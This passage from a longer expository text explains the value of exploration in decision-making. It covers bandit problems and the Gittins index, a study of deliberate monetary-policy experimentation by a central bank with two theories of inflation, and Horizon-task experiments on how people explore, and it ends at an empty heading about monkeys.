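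In all four cases the agent at the break-even point follows the same plan. It pulls the unknown option until the first failure and then takes the known option for the rest of the time. The value of this plan has a simple formula for any n. The agent makes pull number t of the unknown option only if the first t − 1 pulls all succeeded, which has a probability of 1/t. The probability that pull t is reached and also succeeds is 1/(t + 1). Compared with taking the known option throughout, the plan gains

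Σₜ [1/(t + 1) − s/t] = (1 − s)Hₙ − n/(n + 1)

where the sum runs from t = 1 to n and Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The last term never exceeds 1, while Hₙ grows without limit. For any s below 1, then, some horizon is long enough for even this crude plan to beat the known option.

With five or more pulls, the agent can do better by sometimes staying with the unknown option after a failure, so the formula gives only a lower bound on the break-even value. For an upper bound, suppose a single pull of the unknown option revealed x exactly. That pull would give up an expected payoff of s − 1/2. The probability that x is higher than s is 1 − s, and when it is, it exceeds s by (1 − s)/2 on average, so each later pull would gain an expected (1 − s)²/2. Setting the total gain equal to the loss gives s = √n/(√n + 1). With 100 pulls, the break-even value is therefore between 0.81 and 0.91. An agent with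 that horizon should pass up an option that works 80% of the time for one that it expects to work 50% of the time, even though there is only a one in five chance that the new option is better.

### The Gittins index

The Gittins index of an uncertain option is the break-even value for an agent that discounts the future: the success rate s at which it is indifferent between that option and a known one. John Gittins and David Jones introduced it in the early 1970s. An equivalent definition, for an agent with discount factor γ, is

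G = max over τ of E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the option's payoffs, and τ is a rule for when to stop pulling it. The rule may depend on the results so far but must allow at least one pull. The index is the best average payoff, weighted by the discount factor, that the agent can get from the option if it can stop after any pull.

Katehakis and Derman (1985) tabulated it for discount factors up to 0.9 in *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials*, and Villar and colleagues tabulated it for 0.99. All the values below start from a uniform prior.

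| Results so far | Expected success rate | Index, γ = 0.5 | Index, γ = 0.9 | Index, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| One success | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| One failure | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| One of each | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Four of each | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Three of the rows have the same expected success rate, but the index falls towards that rate as the evidence builds up. The difference between the two is how much immediate expected success the agent will give up for the chance to learn something it can use later. With a discount factor of 0.99, an option that has failed in its only trial is still preferable to one that is known to work 69% of the time.

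*A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) shows that, for very patient agents and normally distributed payoffs, the Gittins index approaches the highest plausible value of the option's average payoff. Under a uniform prior on a success rate, the highest possible rate is 1.

### Many options at once

The index is most useful when there are several uncertain options, because backward induction then has to consider every combination of their results. By Villar and colleagues' formulas, a problem with three treatments and 100 patients takes about 1.1 billion evaluations. If the agent can calculate an index for each treatment separately, the same problem takes 4,851 evaluations, and adding a fourth treatment with the same kind of prior doesn't increase that number.

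Gittins and Jones proved that if the options are independent, an agent that always chooses the one with the highest index gets the largest possible expected discounted payoff. The result was unexpected. Weber (2013), in *Bandit Processes and Index Policies*, repeats Peter Whittle's story of an eminent colleague who, when asked how he would react to a solution, replied that the problem was "not of such a nature that it can be solved".

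Weber gives a short proof about a golfer with several balls, and the same argument works for a casino that charges a fee per pull. An option's index is the highest fee at which a player offered only that option would agree to start, given that they can stop whenever they like. At that fee they expect to break even. If bad results push the index below the fee, the casino lowers the fee to match so that the player carries on, and it never raises the fee again. A player who keeps going on these terms breaks even on average.

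The player can now choose among several options, each with its own fee. No option offers an expected profit, so switching between them doesn't either, and expected winnings can't exceed expected fees. Each option's fees can only fall, and earlier payments count for more, so the player pays the largest discounted total by always choosing the option with the highest fee. A player who does this also breaks even on average, because they leave an option only when its fee has just dropped to its index. Their expected winnings therefore equal the largest expected total of fees that a player could pay under any strategy, so no other strategy can give higher expected winnings. The option with the highest fee also has the highest index, because the fee equals the index for every option the player has left alone.

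The argument holds only if each option stays unchanged while the agent pulls another, results on one option give no information about the others, and the discount factor is constant. If the number of pulls is fixed, the value of trying an option depends on how many pulls remain, and the index is only an approximation.

Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, describe the general idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. They illustrate it with a search problem in which the agent can keep only one prize. It already has a prize of 10 and can pay 1 to open either of two boxes. Box A contains 14 with probability 1/2, box B contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. Opening A improves the prize by 1 on average after the fee, and opening B by only 0.6, so a planner that looks one step ahead starts with A. But the agent would pay to open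 A only if its current prize were below 12, while for B the limit is 13. These limits are the boxes' indices, and the agent should open B first because its index is higher. It then expects to finish with 11.4 after fees, compared with 11.3 if it starts with A. Starting with A is worse because an agent that finds the 14 would not then pay to look for the 18.

### Settling on the worse option for ever

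An agent that uses the index correctly can still end up choosing the worse option. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each price. For any fixed discount factor below 1, a seller who follows the optimal plan eventually stops experimenting and may charge the worse price forever.

Suppose the known option works 60% of the time and the discount factor is 0.9. In the table, the untried option has an index of 0.70, so the agent tries it. If the first pull fails, the index drops to 0.50 and the agent switches to the known option. It never switches back, because the agent learns nothing about the other option while pulling the known one. If the unknown option really works 80% of the time, the agent has a 20% chance of abandoning it after a single pull.

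The agent has made no mistake. After that first failure, another try would give up 0.6 − 1/3 = 0.267 on average. The unknown option still has a 16% chance of being better than the known one, but perfect information would be worth only 0.0213 per pull. With a discount factor of 0.9, all the pulls after the next one have a combined weight of 9, so even if the next pull could settle the question, the answer would be worth 0.19, less than the 0.267 given up.

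A more patient agent tolerates more failures before giving up. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later pulls together count as much as 99 undiscounted pulls, and perfect information would be worth 2.1. The index after one failure is 0.70, so the agent tries again. It gives up only after a second failure lowers the index to 0.57. An option that works 80% of the time has a 4% chance of failing on both of its first two pulls. More patience lowers the risk of giving up early but can't remove it, because for any discount factor below 1, some finite run of failures will make the agent stop.

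When both options are uncertain, as with Rothschild's seller, the agent can return to an option it has dropped, but only if the other does badly enough. The dropped option's index doesn't change while it is unused. If the true success rate of the option in use is above that index, there is a positive probability that the index of the option in use will never fall far enough for the agent to switch back. In that case the agent will use the same option forever, even if the other is better.

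The result depends on the agent caring less about the distant future. In 1952 the statistician Herbert Robbins proposed judging a rule by its average payoff as the number of pulls grows without limit. Villar and colleagues point out that a rule can reach the best possible average in every case only if it tries each option infinitely often. Such a rule never stops experimenting, but its experiments can become so rare that they barely lower the average payoff.

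### When the horizon makes no difference

In the earlier example of two treatments with cure rates of 60% and 40%, doctors learn the same amount whichever treatment the next patient gets, because a cure on A is as strong evidence for A as a failure on B. Their choice therefore affects only that patient, who should get the treatment more likely to have the 60% cure rate. A myopic agent would make the same choice, and it is optimal however many patients remain.

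Doctors who see each result before treating the next patient therefore don't need a separate trial. If they follow the myopic rule and toss a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced, they will give the worse treatment to 12.5 patients on average, no matter how many they treat. With 10,000 patients, about 52 get the worse treatment under the best trial that uses Wald's stopping rule, most of them during the trial. Dividing the trial's patients equally between the two treatments is a sacrifice that gains no extra information.

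Feldman (1962), in *Contributions to the "Two-Armed Bandit" Problem*, proved that the myopic rule is optimal at every horizon for any two rival models that differ only in which option is the good one, even if the two success rates don't add up to 1. Chen, Lin and Zhang (2024), in *A Confirmation of a Conjecture on Feldman's Two-Armed Bandit Problem*, show that the same rule also gives the agent the best chance of reaching any target number of successes. They report that earlier researchers had proved this for rates that add up to 1 and had checked other rates for up to eight pulls.

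When the rates don't add up to 1, the options are no longer equally informative. Suppose the rates are 50% and 10%, and the agent is 60% sure that A is the good option. The agent would then learn slightly more from pulling B. With two pulls to make, starting with B lowers expected successes by 0.08 on the first pull and raises them by only 0.032 on the second. Feldman's theorem implies that this sacrifice never increases the expected total, even with a much longer horizon. Every later pull also helps to tell the models apart, so a more informative first pull helps the agent identify the right model only a little sooner.

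The horizon matters only when learning requires a sacrifice, and even then not always. It matters a great deal if one option reveals nothing. Suppose option A always has a success rate of 50%, while B has a rate of 90% under one model and never works under the other. Keener (1985), in *Further Contributions to the "Two-Armed Bandit" Problem*, shows that with two models and an unlimited horizon, the best plan is to choose one option when the probability of a given model is above some threshold and the other when it is below. Here a single success proves that B is good, and at the threshold a single failure is enough to send the agent back to A for ever. The threshold p therefore satisfies

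0.5/(1 − γ) = 0.9p + γ[0.9p × 0.9/(1 − γ) + (1 − 0.9p) × 0.5/(1 − γ)]

A myopic agent tries B only if it is at least 56% sure that B is good. With a discount factor of 0.9 the threshold falls to 12%, and with 0.99 it falls to 1.4%. In Feldman's problem the threshold is 50% for all three agents. *A Note on the Bernoulli Two-Armed Bandit Problem* (Kelley, 1974) covers the cases between these two problems and gives the exact conditions on the four success rates under which the myopic choice is optimal.

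## A central bank with two theories of inflation

An agent that stops using one option in a bandit problem learns nothing more about that option. A central bank can learn from each quarter's figures even if it doesn't experiment, because unemployment and inflation keep moving anyway. In *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*, Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2005) calculated how much a central bank would gain by also experimenting deliberately. For a bank that knew what the US Federal Reserve could have known in the early 1960s, the gain is very small, even if the bank plans decades ahead.

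### Two models that fit the same data

The bank is unsure how to interpret the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In 1960 the economists Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow presented it as a menu from which American policymakers could choose. In the 1970s Robert Lucas and others argued that only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment, so a bank gains nothing from inflation that the public sees coming. Cogley and colleagues turn each view into a world-model:

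Samuelson–Solow: U′ = 0.0023 + 0.7971 U − 0.2761 π′ + shock

Lucas: U′ = 0.0007 + 0.8468 U − 0.2489 (π′ − v) + shock

U is this quarter's unemployment rate minus the natural rate, approximated by a slow-moving average of past unemployment. U′ is the same gap next quarter. The bank plans inflation of v for next quarter, and the public expects the same. Actual inflation, π′, is v plus another shock. All these numbers are fractions, so 0.01 is one percentage point. Each shock has a standard deviation of about 0.55 percentage points.

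The coefficients come from quarterly US data for 1948 to early 1963, which the two models fit about equally well. The bank treats the coefficients as known and is unsure only about which model is true. It tries to minimise the expected value of

Σ γᵗ × ½(Uₜ² + λvₜ²)

where the discount factor γ is 0.995 per quarter, giving an effective horizon of 200 quarters, or 50 years. The weight on inflation, λ, is 0.1 in the main case, so the bank cares mostly about unemployment.

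If the bank is sure of the Lucas model, it should always plan zero inflation, because in that model planned inflation does only harm. If it is sure of the Samuelson–Solow model, its best rule is about v = 0.007 + 1.5U. The bank then plans inflation of 0.7% a quarter when unemployment is at the natural rate, and 4.5% a quarter when unemployment is 2.5 points above it. Under that model, this rule brings average unemployment almost down to the natural rate, whereas zero inflation would leave it 1.1 points above.

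The label "Samuelson–Solow" simplifies what the two economists believed. Sargent points out in *The Evolution of Economic Understanding and Postwar Stabilization Policy* that their 1960 article described only a short-run trade-off and warned that policy could shift it in the longer run.

### Planning with and without the value of learning

Write p for the bank's probability that the Samuelson–Solow model is true. After each quarter, Bayes' rule gives a new probability p′:

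p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × P(U′ | Samuelson–Solow) / P(U′ | Lucas)

A bank that experiments deliberately includes p in its belief state and plans with

V(U, p) = maxᵥ { −½(U² + λv²) + γ[p E₁V(U′, p′) + (1 − p) E₂V(U′, p′)] }

where E₁ and E₂ are averages over next quarter's shocks under the Samuelson–Solow and Lucas models. The choice of v matters in three ways. It has an immediate cost, it changes next quarter's unemployment if the Samuelson–Solow model is true, and it affects how strongly next quarter's figures will favour one model over the other. The last of these gives the bank a reason to experiment.

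A passive learner solves the same problem with p in place of p′:

W̃(U, p) = maxᵥ { −½(U² + λv²) + γ[p E₁W̃(U′, p) + (1 − p) E₂W̃(U′, p)] }

The bank plans as if its current probability, p, will never change. When new figures arrive, it updates p by Bayes' rule and makes a new plan on the same assumption. Its planning horizon is unlimited, but its look-ahead depth is zero. Economists call this the anticipated-utility approach, a term from David Kreps.

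W̃ is the value that the passive bank would get if its beliefs never changed. Since they do change, Cogley and colleagues use a third equation to find what its policy is really worth. They take the passive rule w(U, p), the v that solves the second equation, and let p change as Bayes' rule requires:

W(U, p) = −½(U² + λw²) + γ[p E₁W(U′, p′) + (1 − p) E₂W(U′, p′)]

The experimenting bank could always copy the passive rule, so V is never below W. The difference V − W is the value of deliberate experimentation. It is zero when p is 0 or 1, because no evidence can change the beliefs of a bank that is already certain.

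### How much the bank gains

In the main case, V lies between about −0.035 and −0.005, depending on unemployment and p. The gap V − W is never more than about 0.000025, or half of one per cent of V's magnitude. A gap of that size is roughly what the bank loses in a single quarter when unemployment is half a percentage point or slightly more from the natural rate.

The two policies differ more, by up to about 0.8 percentage points of planned inflation per quarter. This difference barely affects the result because small departures from the best policy do little harm.

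The experimenting bank plans more inflation than the passive bank when unemployment is high, and less when it is low. Judging from the equations, this is probably because the bank learns more when the two models' forecasts are further apart. If v = 0.0058 − 0.18U, both models forecast the same unemployment, so the bank would learn almost nothing from the next figures. A bank that gives the Samuelson–Solow model substantial weight already plans more inflation than this when unemployment is high and less when it is low, and going further in the same direction widens the gap between the forecasts. Cogley and colleagues call this a kind of opportunism, since the best time to test a stimulus is when unemployment is high and the bank would want one anyway.

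Experimentation is worth most when p is 0.28, meaning that the bank leans towards the Lucas model. A bank that is nearly sure of the Samuelson–Solow model produces plenty of evidence about whether that model is right, because it varies inflation a great deal as unemployment changes. It gets much less evidence if it is nearly sure of the Lucas model, because it then keeps inflation close to zero.

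### How long it takes to learn the truth

Cogley and colleagues also simulated how long each bank would take to become 99% sure of the true model. The table gives median times when unemployment starts at the natural rate.

| True model | Starting probability of the true model | Quarters, deliberate experimentation | Quarters, passive learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuelson–Solow | 1% | 247 | 267 |
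| Samuelson–Solow | 28% | 52 | 65 |
| Samuelson–Solow | 50% | 39 | 45 |
| Lucas | 1% | 97 | 107 |
| Lucas | 50% | 87 | 93 |
| Lucas | 72% | 80 | 90 |

Across all the simulations, deliberate experimentation shortens the median wait by about two years, or 10%. Starting beliefs matter much more. A bank that wrongly gives the Lucas model a 99% probability takes more than 60 years to correct itself, while one that makes the opposite mistake takes about 25 years, because its active policy soon shows that inflation is not lowering unemployment.

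If the bank starts with even odds on the two models, it learns faster when the Samuelson–Solow model is true. As it becomes more confident in that model, it varies inflation more, which produces more evidence. If the Lucas model is true, the bank varies inflation less and less, so learning slows down. In one simulation where the Lucas model is true, p falls from 0.75 to about 0.15 within a year, but the bank remains noticeably uncertain for more than a decade.

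### Why patience adds so little

In the published version of the paper, Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2007) attribute the small gain to random shocks, which are large enough to provide "ample unintentional experimentation". Surprises in inflation do little by themselves to distinguish the models, because a surprise of one point lowers unemployment by 0.28 points under one model and 0.25 under the other. Shocks to unemployment are more useful because they lead even a passive bank to change its planned inflation, and the models predict different outcomes after that change.

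Suppose unemployment is 2.5 points above the natural rate, and a bank that is nearly sure of the Samuelson–Solow model plans 4.5% inflation for the next quarter. The two models' forecasts of unemployment then differ by 1.2 points, about twice the standard deviation of the forecast error. One such quarter typically multiplies the odds in favour of the true model by nearly ten. If unemployment is at the natural rate and the bank plans no inflation, the forecasts differ by only 0.16 points, and a typical quarter multiplies the odds by 1.04.

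Free evidence limits how much a longer horizon can add to the value of a test. Suppose the farmer could learn the answer from a neighbour's fields after 20 years, at no cost. The laboratory test would then be worth 0.1 per year for those 20 years, or 2 in all. It costs 5, so it would not be worth buying however far ahead the farmer planned. Similarly, a central bank that experiments deliberately learns the truth about two years sooner than one that does not, and once both have learned it they follow the same policy. Rothschild's seller, by contrast, can stop receiving evidence for good while charging the wrong price, so a test that corrects the mistake keeps adding to profits until the end of the seller's planning horizon.

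### Other weights on inflation

The value of experimentation rises and then falls as the bank cares more about inflation. When λ increases from 0.1 to 1, a passive bank varies inflation less and so produces less evidence by accident. Deliberate experimentation makes up for part of this, and its value rises significantly. At λ = 16, inflation carries such a heavy penalty that both the passive and the experimenting bank keep it very low, and experimentation is worth less than at either lower value of λ.

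The difference in value is small, but the difference in inflation can be large. Cogley and colleagues simulated ten-year periods in which the Lucas model was true. With λ = 1 and p starting at 0.25, the passive bank produced average inflation up to 44% higher, because it took longer to stop trying to lower unemployment. Average unemployment was the same, since planned inflation has no effect on it in the Lucas model.

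When the Samuelson–Solow model was true, experimentation made unemployment less variable but inflation considerably more variable. With λ = 1, p starting at 0.25 and high initial unemployment, the standard deviation of inflation was about 65% higher under the experimenting bank, while that of unemployment was about 3% lower.

### Objections to experimenting on an economy

Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, wrote in 1998 that "you don't conduct policy experiments on a real economy" just to improve statistical estimates. Lucas wrote in 1981 that large social experiments are "best admired at a distance", and that economists should have some confidence in the parts of a programme before trying it on their neighbours.

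Cogley and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for this advice. Blinder and Lucas may suspect that the bank is considering too few models, that all of them are wrong, or that nobody can assign sensible prior probabilities to them. In any of these cases the bank would be solving the wrong problem. They may also think the right problem is too hard to solve, because each additional model or unknown coefficient makes the first planning equation much more difficult.

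The closeness of V and W can also be read as a sign that good experiments are hard to design. V is the value of the best possible experiment, and many others would be worse than passive learning, so the bank would have little room for error. In this example, the calculation supports Blinder's practical advice, which Cogley and colleagues interpret as a recommendation to learn without deliberately experimenting, as their passive bank does.

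The calculation doesn't settle Lucas's concern about who would be harmed by such experiments. People generally can't opt out of their country's monetary policy the way they can refuse to take part in a medical trial. But the best experimental policy mostly exaggerates changes in inflation that the bank would make anyway, so it is far less reckless than Lucas's remark suggests.

The public may also react to the experiment itself. *Uncertainty and Monetary Policy Experimentation*, a review for the Bank of Canada by Cacciatore, Matveev and Sekkel (2022), cites work by Martin Ellison and Natacha Valla in which a policy designed to produce information also makes inflation expectations more volatile, which leaves people worse off. This can't happen in the model of Cogley and colleagues, because the public always expects exactly the inflation that the bank plans.

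### When both models may be wrong

In the commentary on Samuelson and Solow, Sargent notes that the usual advice to learn by Bayes' rule assumes someone has already formulated a single model, however uncertain. A bank with two models and a prior over them meets this condition, because together they form one larger model, but it has ruled out every other theory in advance.

*Robustness and U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation* (Cogley, Colacito and colleagues, 2008) gives the bank doubts of this kind. The bank still has the Samuelson–Solow and Lucas models, but it fears that both models and its prior probabilities are inaccurate. The method comes from work by Sargent and Lars Hansen, a coauthor of the 2008 paper. In its basic form, the planner considers many alternatives close to its own model and chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome among them.

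Distrust of the models and distrust of the prior affect policy differently. According to Cacciatore and colleagues, the 2008 paper and the earlier results together imply that doubts about the problem's specification further reduce deliberate experimentation. A bank with less confidence in its models has less reason to trust its estimate of what it would learn from an experiment, because it plans the experiment using those models.

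### Central banks with several models

More recent studies mostly cover how a bank should act when it has several models but does not experiment to choose among them. Cogley, de Paoli and colleagues (2011), in *A Bayesian approach to optimal monetary policy with parameter and model uncertainty*, estimated four models of the UK economy and looked for one interest-rate rule to use with all of them. They ruled out experimentation because earlier studies had found only small gains from it and because many policymakers consider it hazardous or unethical.

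A policy designed for the models in which people look ahead also works fairly well in the model in which they don't, but a policy designed for that model gives very bad results in the others. Their best rule therefore leans towards the models in which a wrong policy does the most damage, rather than simply following the most probable one. An improbable model can have a large influence for the same reason. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) describes another study by Cogley and Sargent, which uses three models to explain why the Federal Reserve was slow to bring down inflation in the 1970s. Cogley and colleagues recall that, in that study, traditional Keynesian models dominated policy even when their probabilities were close to zero.

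Deak, Levine and colleagues (2023) design an interest-rate rule to work across four models that differ in how people form expectations. *Decision synthesis in monetary policy* (2024) weights models by the decisions they lead to as well as by how well they forecast. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, come closer to the original question. They point out that a bank's interventions change what it will know later, and that a bank overlooks this if it just makes a new plan each period. But they mainly compare treating estimates as exact with allowing for their uncertainty. In simulations, treating estimates as exact made median expected regret three to eight times as high, depending on how the bank carried out its policy. In that setting at least, a bank can gain a good deal by accounting for its uncertainty, even before it does anything to reduce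 it.

### When the coefficients are unknown

Deliberate experimentation can be worth more when the bank doesn't know how strongly its policy affects the economy. Wieland (1999), in *Monetary Policy, Parameter Uncertainty and Optimal Learning*, studied the kind of uncertainty Germany's central bank faced after reunification in 1990, when it had little information about how much money East Germans would want to hold. In the simulations, a policy that separated learning from control could keep inflation too high for a long time, while deliberate experimentation stabilised the economy significantly better.

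Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, show how a bank can get stuck in such cases. For example, suppose inflation really equals 5 − x plus random noise, where x measures how far the bank tightens policy. The bank wants to minimize (inflation − 2)² + x². The best choice is x = 1.5, which gives average inflation of 3.5. But a bank that has become nearly certain that inflation equals 7 − 2x will choose x = 2 and expect inflation of 3. Inflation will then average 3, as the bank expected. Its estimates of the intercept and the slope are both wrong, but the errors cancel at x = 2. More noise in inflation won't reveal the mistake, because the bank can learn how strongly x affects inflation only by changing x.

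Planning ahead does not reliably solve this problem. Kaji and colleagues prove that, for any discount factor below 1, a bank that starts out confident enough can stay near such a mistaken belief with probability arbitrarily close to 1, even if it experiments optimally. Small changes in policy do little harm but also provide little valuable information, and the bank eventually stops making changes large enough to learn from. This is compatible with Wieland's result, because experimentation can improve policy without ever revealing the whole truth.

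Cogley and colleagues' bank escapes the trap because it has only two candidate models, with known coefficients, and shocks keep moving it away from policies under which the models' forecasts agree. If the coefficients drift, the bank never finishes learning, because old evidence gradually stops being relevant. *Learning and Control* (Wieland, 1999) finds that the best decisions in a changing environment include some experimentation. *Learning, Stabilization and Credibility* (Beck and Wieland, 2001) extends the problem to a central bank whose policy also affects the public's expectations.

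Cacciatore and colleagues report that most studies still find small gains in ordinary times. They expect larger gains after a major structural change or an unprecedented shock, when the bank has few relevant data. After the COVID-19 pandemic, they suggested that central banks might cautiously test how far unemployment could fall before inflation rose, as long as the public still trusted them to bring inflation back to target.

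## People, monkeys and language models given one choice or several

Experiments are needed to find out whether anyone gives up as much to learn as the equations imply they should. In 2014 the psychologist Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced the Horizon task, an experiment that varies how many choices players have left while keeping their evidence the same. If people weigh what they could learn against what they would give up, they should be more willing to try an unfamiliar option when they have several choices left than when they have only one.

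### How the Horizon task works

A player chooses between two slot machines on a screen. Each machine's payouts vary around its own average with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the averages can change from one game to the next (*Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*). One machine averages 40 or 60 points, and players earn a bonus in proportion to their total (*Differential Effects of Psychotic Illness on Directed and Random Exploration*).

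In each game, the experimenter chooses the machine for the first four plays. The player tries one machine three times and the other once in some games, and each machine twice in the rest. The player then makes one free choice in a short game, or six in a long one.

Information from the first free choice is useless in a short game, but in a long one it can improve the next five choices. Suppose the player has no prior expectations about the averages and plans to learn only from that first choice. In a long game, the player should choose the machine seen once unless its average so far is more than about 4 points below that of the machine seen three times.

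Researchers compare only the first free choice, because at that point players of short and long games have the same kind of evidence. Later choices are harder to interpret. People keep playing the machine they like, so after a few rounds the machine with the better record is usually also the more familiar one. If a player then switches to the other machine, it is hard to tell whether they want information or chose carelessly. The dictated plays break this link between familiarity and payoff.

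### Seeking information and choosing at random

Psychologists distinguish two ways of exploring. In directed exploration, players favour the machine they know less about. In random exploration, their choices become more variable, so they sometimes pick the machine that looks worse.

*A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* uses the two kinds of opening to measure directed and random exploration separately. It measures directed exploration in the games with unequal openings, by how much more often people choose the machine seen once when the game is long than when it is short. It measures random exploration in the games with equal openings, by how much more often people choose the machine with the lower average when the game is long than when it is short.

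Short games are the baseline because some people like or avoid uncertainty even when they can't use what they learn, and everyone's choices vary somewhat. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* points out that comparing long games with short ones controls for both tendencies. This works only if a longer game does not itself change how much someone likes uncertainty.

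Researchers also fit a simple model to the first free choice:

P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ΔR + A·ΔI + B)/σ))

ΔR is the left machine's average payoff so far minus the right machine's. ΔI is 1 if the player has seen the left machine less often, −1 if they have seen the right machine less often, and 0 if they have seen both equally often. B is any preference for one side. A is the information bonus, the number of points the player will give up to try the less familiar machine. σ is the decision noise, and the higher it is, the less choices depend on the other terms. Researchers estimate A and σ separately for short and long games.

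For example, suppose the less familiar machine has given 6 fewer points on average, and the player has no preference for either side. With no information bonus and a decision noise of 5, the player chooses it 23% of the time. An information bonus of 6 raises this to 50%. Doubling the noise without adding a bonus raises it to 35%. When both machines are equally familiar, the information bonus has no effect, so only noise can make the player choose the worse-looking machine more often.

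Directed and random exploration also seem to have different causes. Magnetic stimulation of the right frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, affected directed exploration but not random exploration. How much people discount delayed rewards also correlates only with their directed exploration.

### What people do

The original study had 31 participants, according to *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025), which reused its data. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) pooled later data from 1,392 people and about 1.27 million trials. Both kinds of exploration increased in long games, with t-statistics of 15.7 for the information bonus, 15.0 for decision noise after equal openings and 12.3 for decision noise after unequal ones.

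With so many participants, even a moderate effect produces a large t-statistic. The average increase in the information bonus was about 0.42 times the standard deviation of the change across people. If those changes followed a normal distribution, about a third of people would have shown no increase, although some of the variation between people must be measurement error.

The value of information predicts the increase in directed exploration, but the increase in random exploration is harder to explain. A player who has seen each machine twice will learn about the same amount from either one on the next play, so an ideal planner would choose the one that looks better. The doctors who learned equally from both treatments were in a similar position, and the myopic choice was best for them at every horizon.

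Luo and colleagues tested whether the extra variability in long games had a pattern that the simple model missed. They trained several kinds of neural network to predict the first free choice and checked how often the predictions were right.

| Method of prediction | Correct in short games | Correct in long games |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model, same parameters for everyone | 80.7% | 73.2% |
| Neural networks, without the player's identity | 81.1% | 73.1% |
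| Neural networks, with the player's identity | 81.9% | 75.9% |
| Neural networks, each person's first game only | 82.8% | 75.3% |

Knowing who was playing made choices easier to predict, but those in long games remained about 6 percentage points harder to predict than those in short games. The gap was already there in people's first game, so practice did not cause it. Within long games, choices generally became more predictable as fewer remained. Luo and colleagues conclude that the extra variability is substantially random, and they describe randomness as an effective way to explore that takes little computation. People can explore this way simply by choosing less carefully when they have more choices left, without working out what they would learn from any particular choice.

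*Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* reports similar results from a related game with more than two options. In long games, participants chose the option with the best record less often and chose options they knew less about. Both effects had a size of about 0.80, on a scale where 0.5 counts as large.

### Children

*Beyond Rewards* (Dahmani, Amir and Gopnik, 2025) reports a series of studies in which both children and adults took account of the value of information and the time horizon. Earlier research had found that American children aged 3 to 8 try uncertain options at strikingly high rates, even when they lose rewards by doing so and adults explicitly tell them to seek rewards. It also found that adults explore much less and are more sensitive to the rewards they lose by exploring.

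The evidence on how adaptation to the horizon changes with age is mixed. Zhuang, Niebaum and Munakata (2023), in *Changes in Adaptation to Time Horizons across Development*, gave a simplified task to 43 children aged 5 to 6, 40 aged 11 to 12, and 49 adults. The older groups adapted more to the horizon. In *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth*, young people picked either one apple or six. They chose less familiar options in the six-apple games, even when those options had a lower expected payoff, but this effect did not differ significantly between the three age groups.

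### When people learn the same whatever they choose

People might explore more in a longer game because information is more valuable there, or because they follow a rule of thumb such as "try the unfamiliar option while there is plenty of time", without considering what they would learn. To tell these explanations apart, Nussenbaum and Daw (2024), in *Individual differences in strategic exploration may reflect rational consideration of learning*, kept the difference in game length but removed the link between choosing an option and learning about it.

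In an online experiment, 163 adults aged 18 to 30 played 160 games. The players picked apples from two trees and tried to get the largest ones. They first had to pick three apples from one tree and one from the other, and then had either one or four free choices. Pictures of monkeys showed how many choices remained. In half of the blocks, players saw only the apples they picked. In the other half, after each free choice they also saw the apple they would have got from the other tree.

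A player who sees the next apple from both trees, whichever tree they choose, should have no reason to experiment. Choosing the uncertain tree provides no additional information, so the value of information from that choice is zero in both long and short games. In either game, a player who wants the largest apples should choose the tree with the higher expected payoff.

However, even in the blocks where they saw both apples, players chose the uncertain tree more often in long games (regression coefficient for the horizon 0.07, standard error 0.02, p = 0.003). The effect of the horizon did not differ significantly between the two kinds of block (p = 0.072). Players chose the uncertain tree less often overall when they saw both apples, so they paid some attention to whether they would learn anything by choosing it.

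This result weakens the usual interpretation of the Horizon task. If people explore more in long games even when exploring provides no extra information, then exploring more in long games is not enough to show that they calculate the value of information. An ordinary Horizon task cannot distinguish this calculation from a rule of thumb, because the value of information always increases with the length of the game.

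Nussenbaum and Daw offer an explanation that preserves part of the calculation, which is that players may learn less from an apple they only see than from one they receive. Apples from the tree they had not chosen influenced later choices 77% as much, on average, as apples they had picked. A player who knows this has some reason to pick from the uncertain tree, because they will learn more from the result. Players who learned the most from the other tree's apples also reduced their exploration the most when they could see apples from both trees.

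That correlation supports the explanation, but players who paid closer attention might both learn more from the other tree and notice that they no longer needed to explore. The size of the effect is also a problem. With a learning ratio of 77%, picking from the uncertain tree would add only about a quarter as much to what a player learned about that tree as it did in the ordinary blocks, so the effect of the horizon should have fallen considerably. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether it did.

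In a later experiment with 69 people, Nussenbaum and Daw (2025, *Good and consequential counterfactual outcomes are prioritized during learning*) found that people learn selectively from options they did not choose. Participants gave most weight to large outcomes and to outcomes better than their own. This fits the idea that information people merely see is worth less to them than it would be to an ideal planner.

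The 2024 paper raises two other possibilities. People may take more risks when they know they have more choices to come, in which case short games are not a clean baseline for long ones. Or they may use the number of remaining choices as a cue for how much to explore. This cue would usually work well, since information is normally more valuable in longer games, and it would save people from planning several steps ahead.

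### Monkeys with the same control

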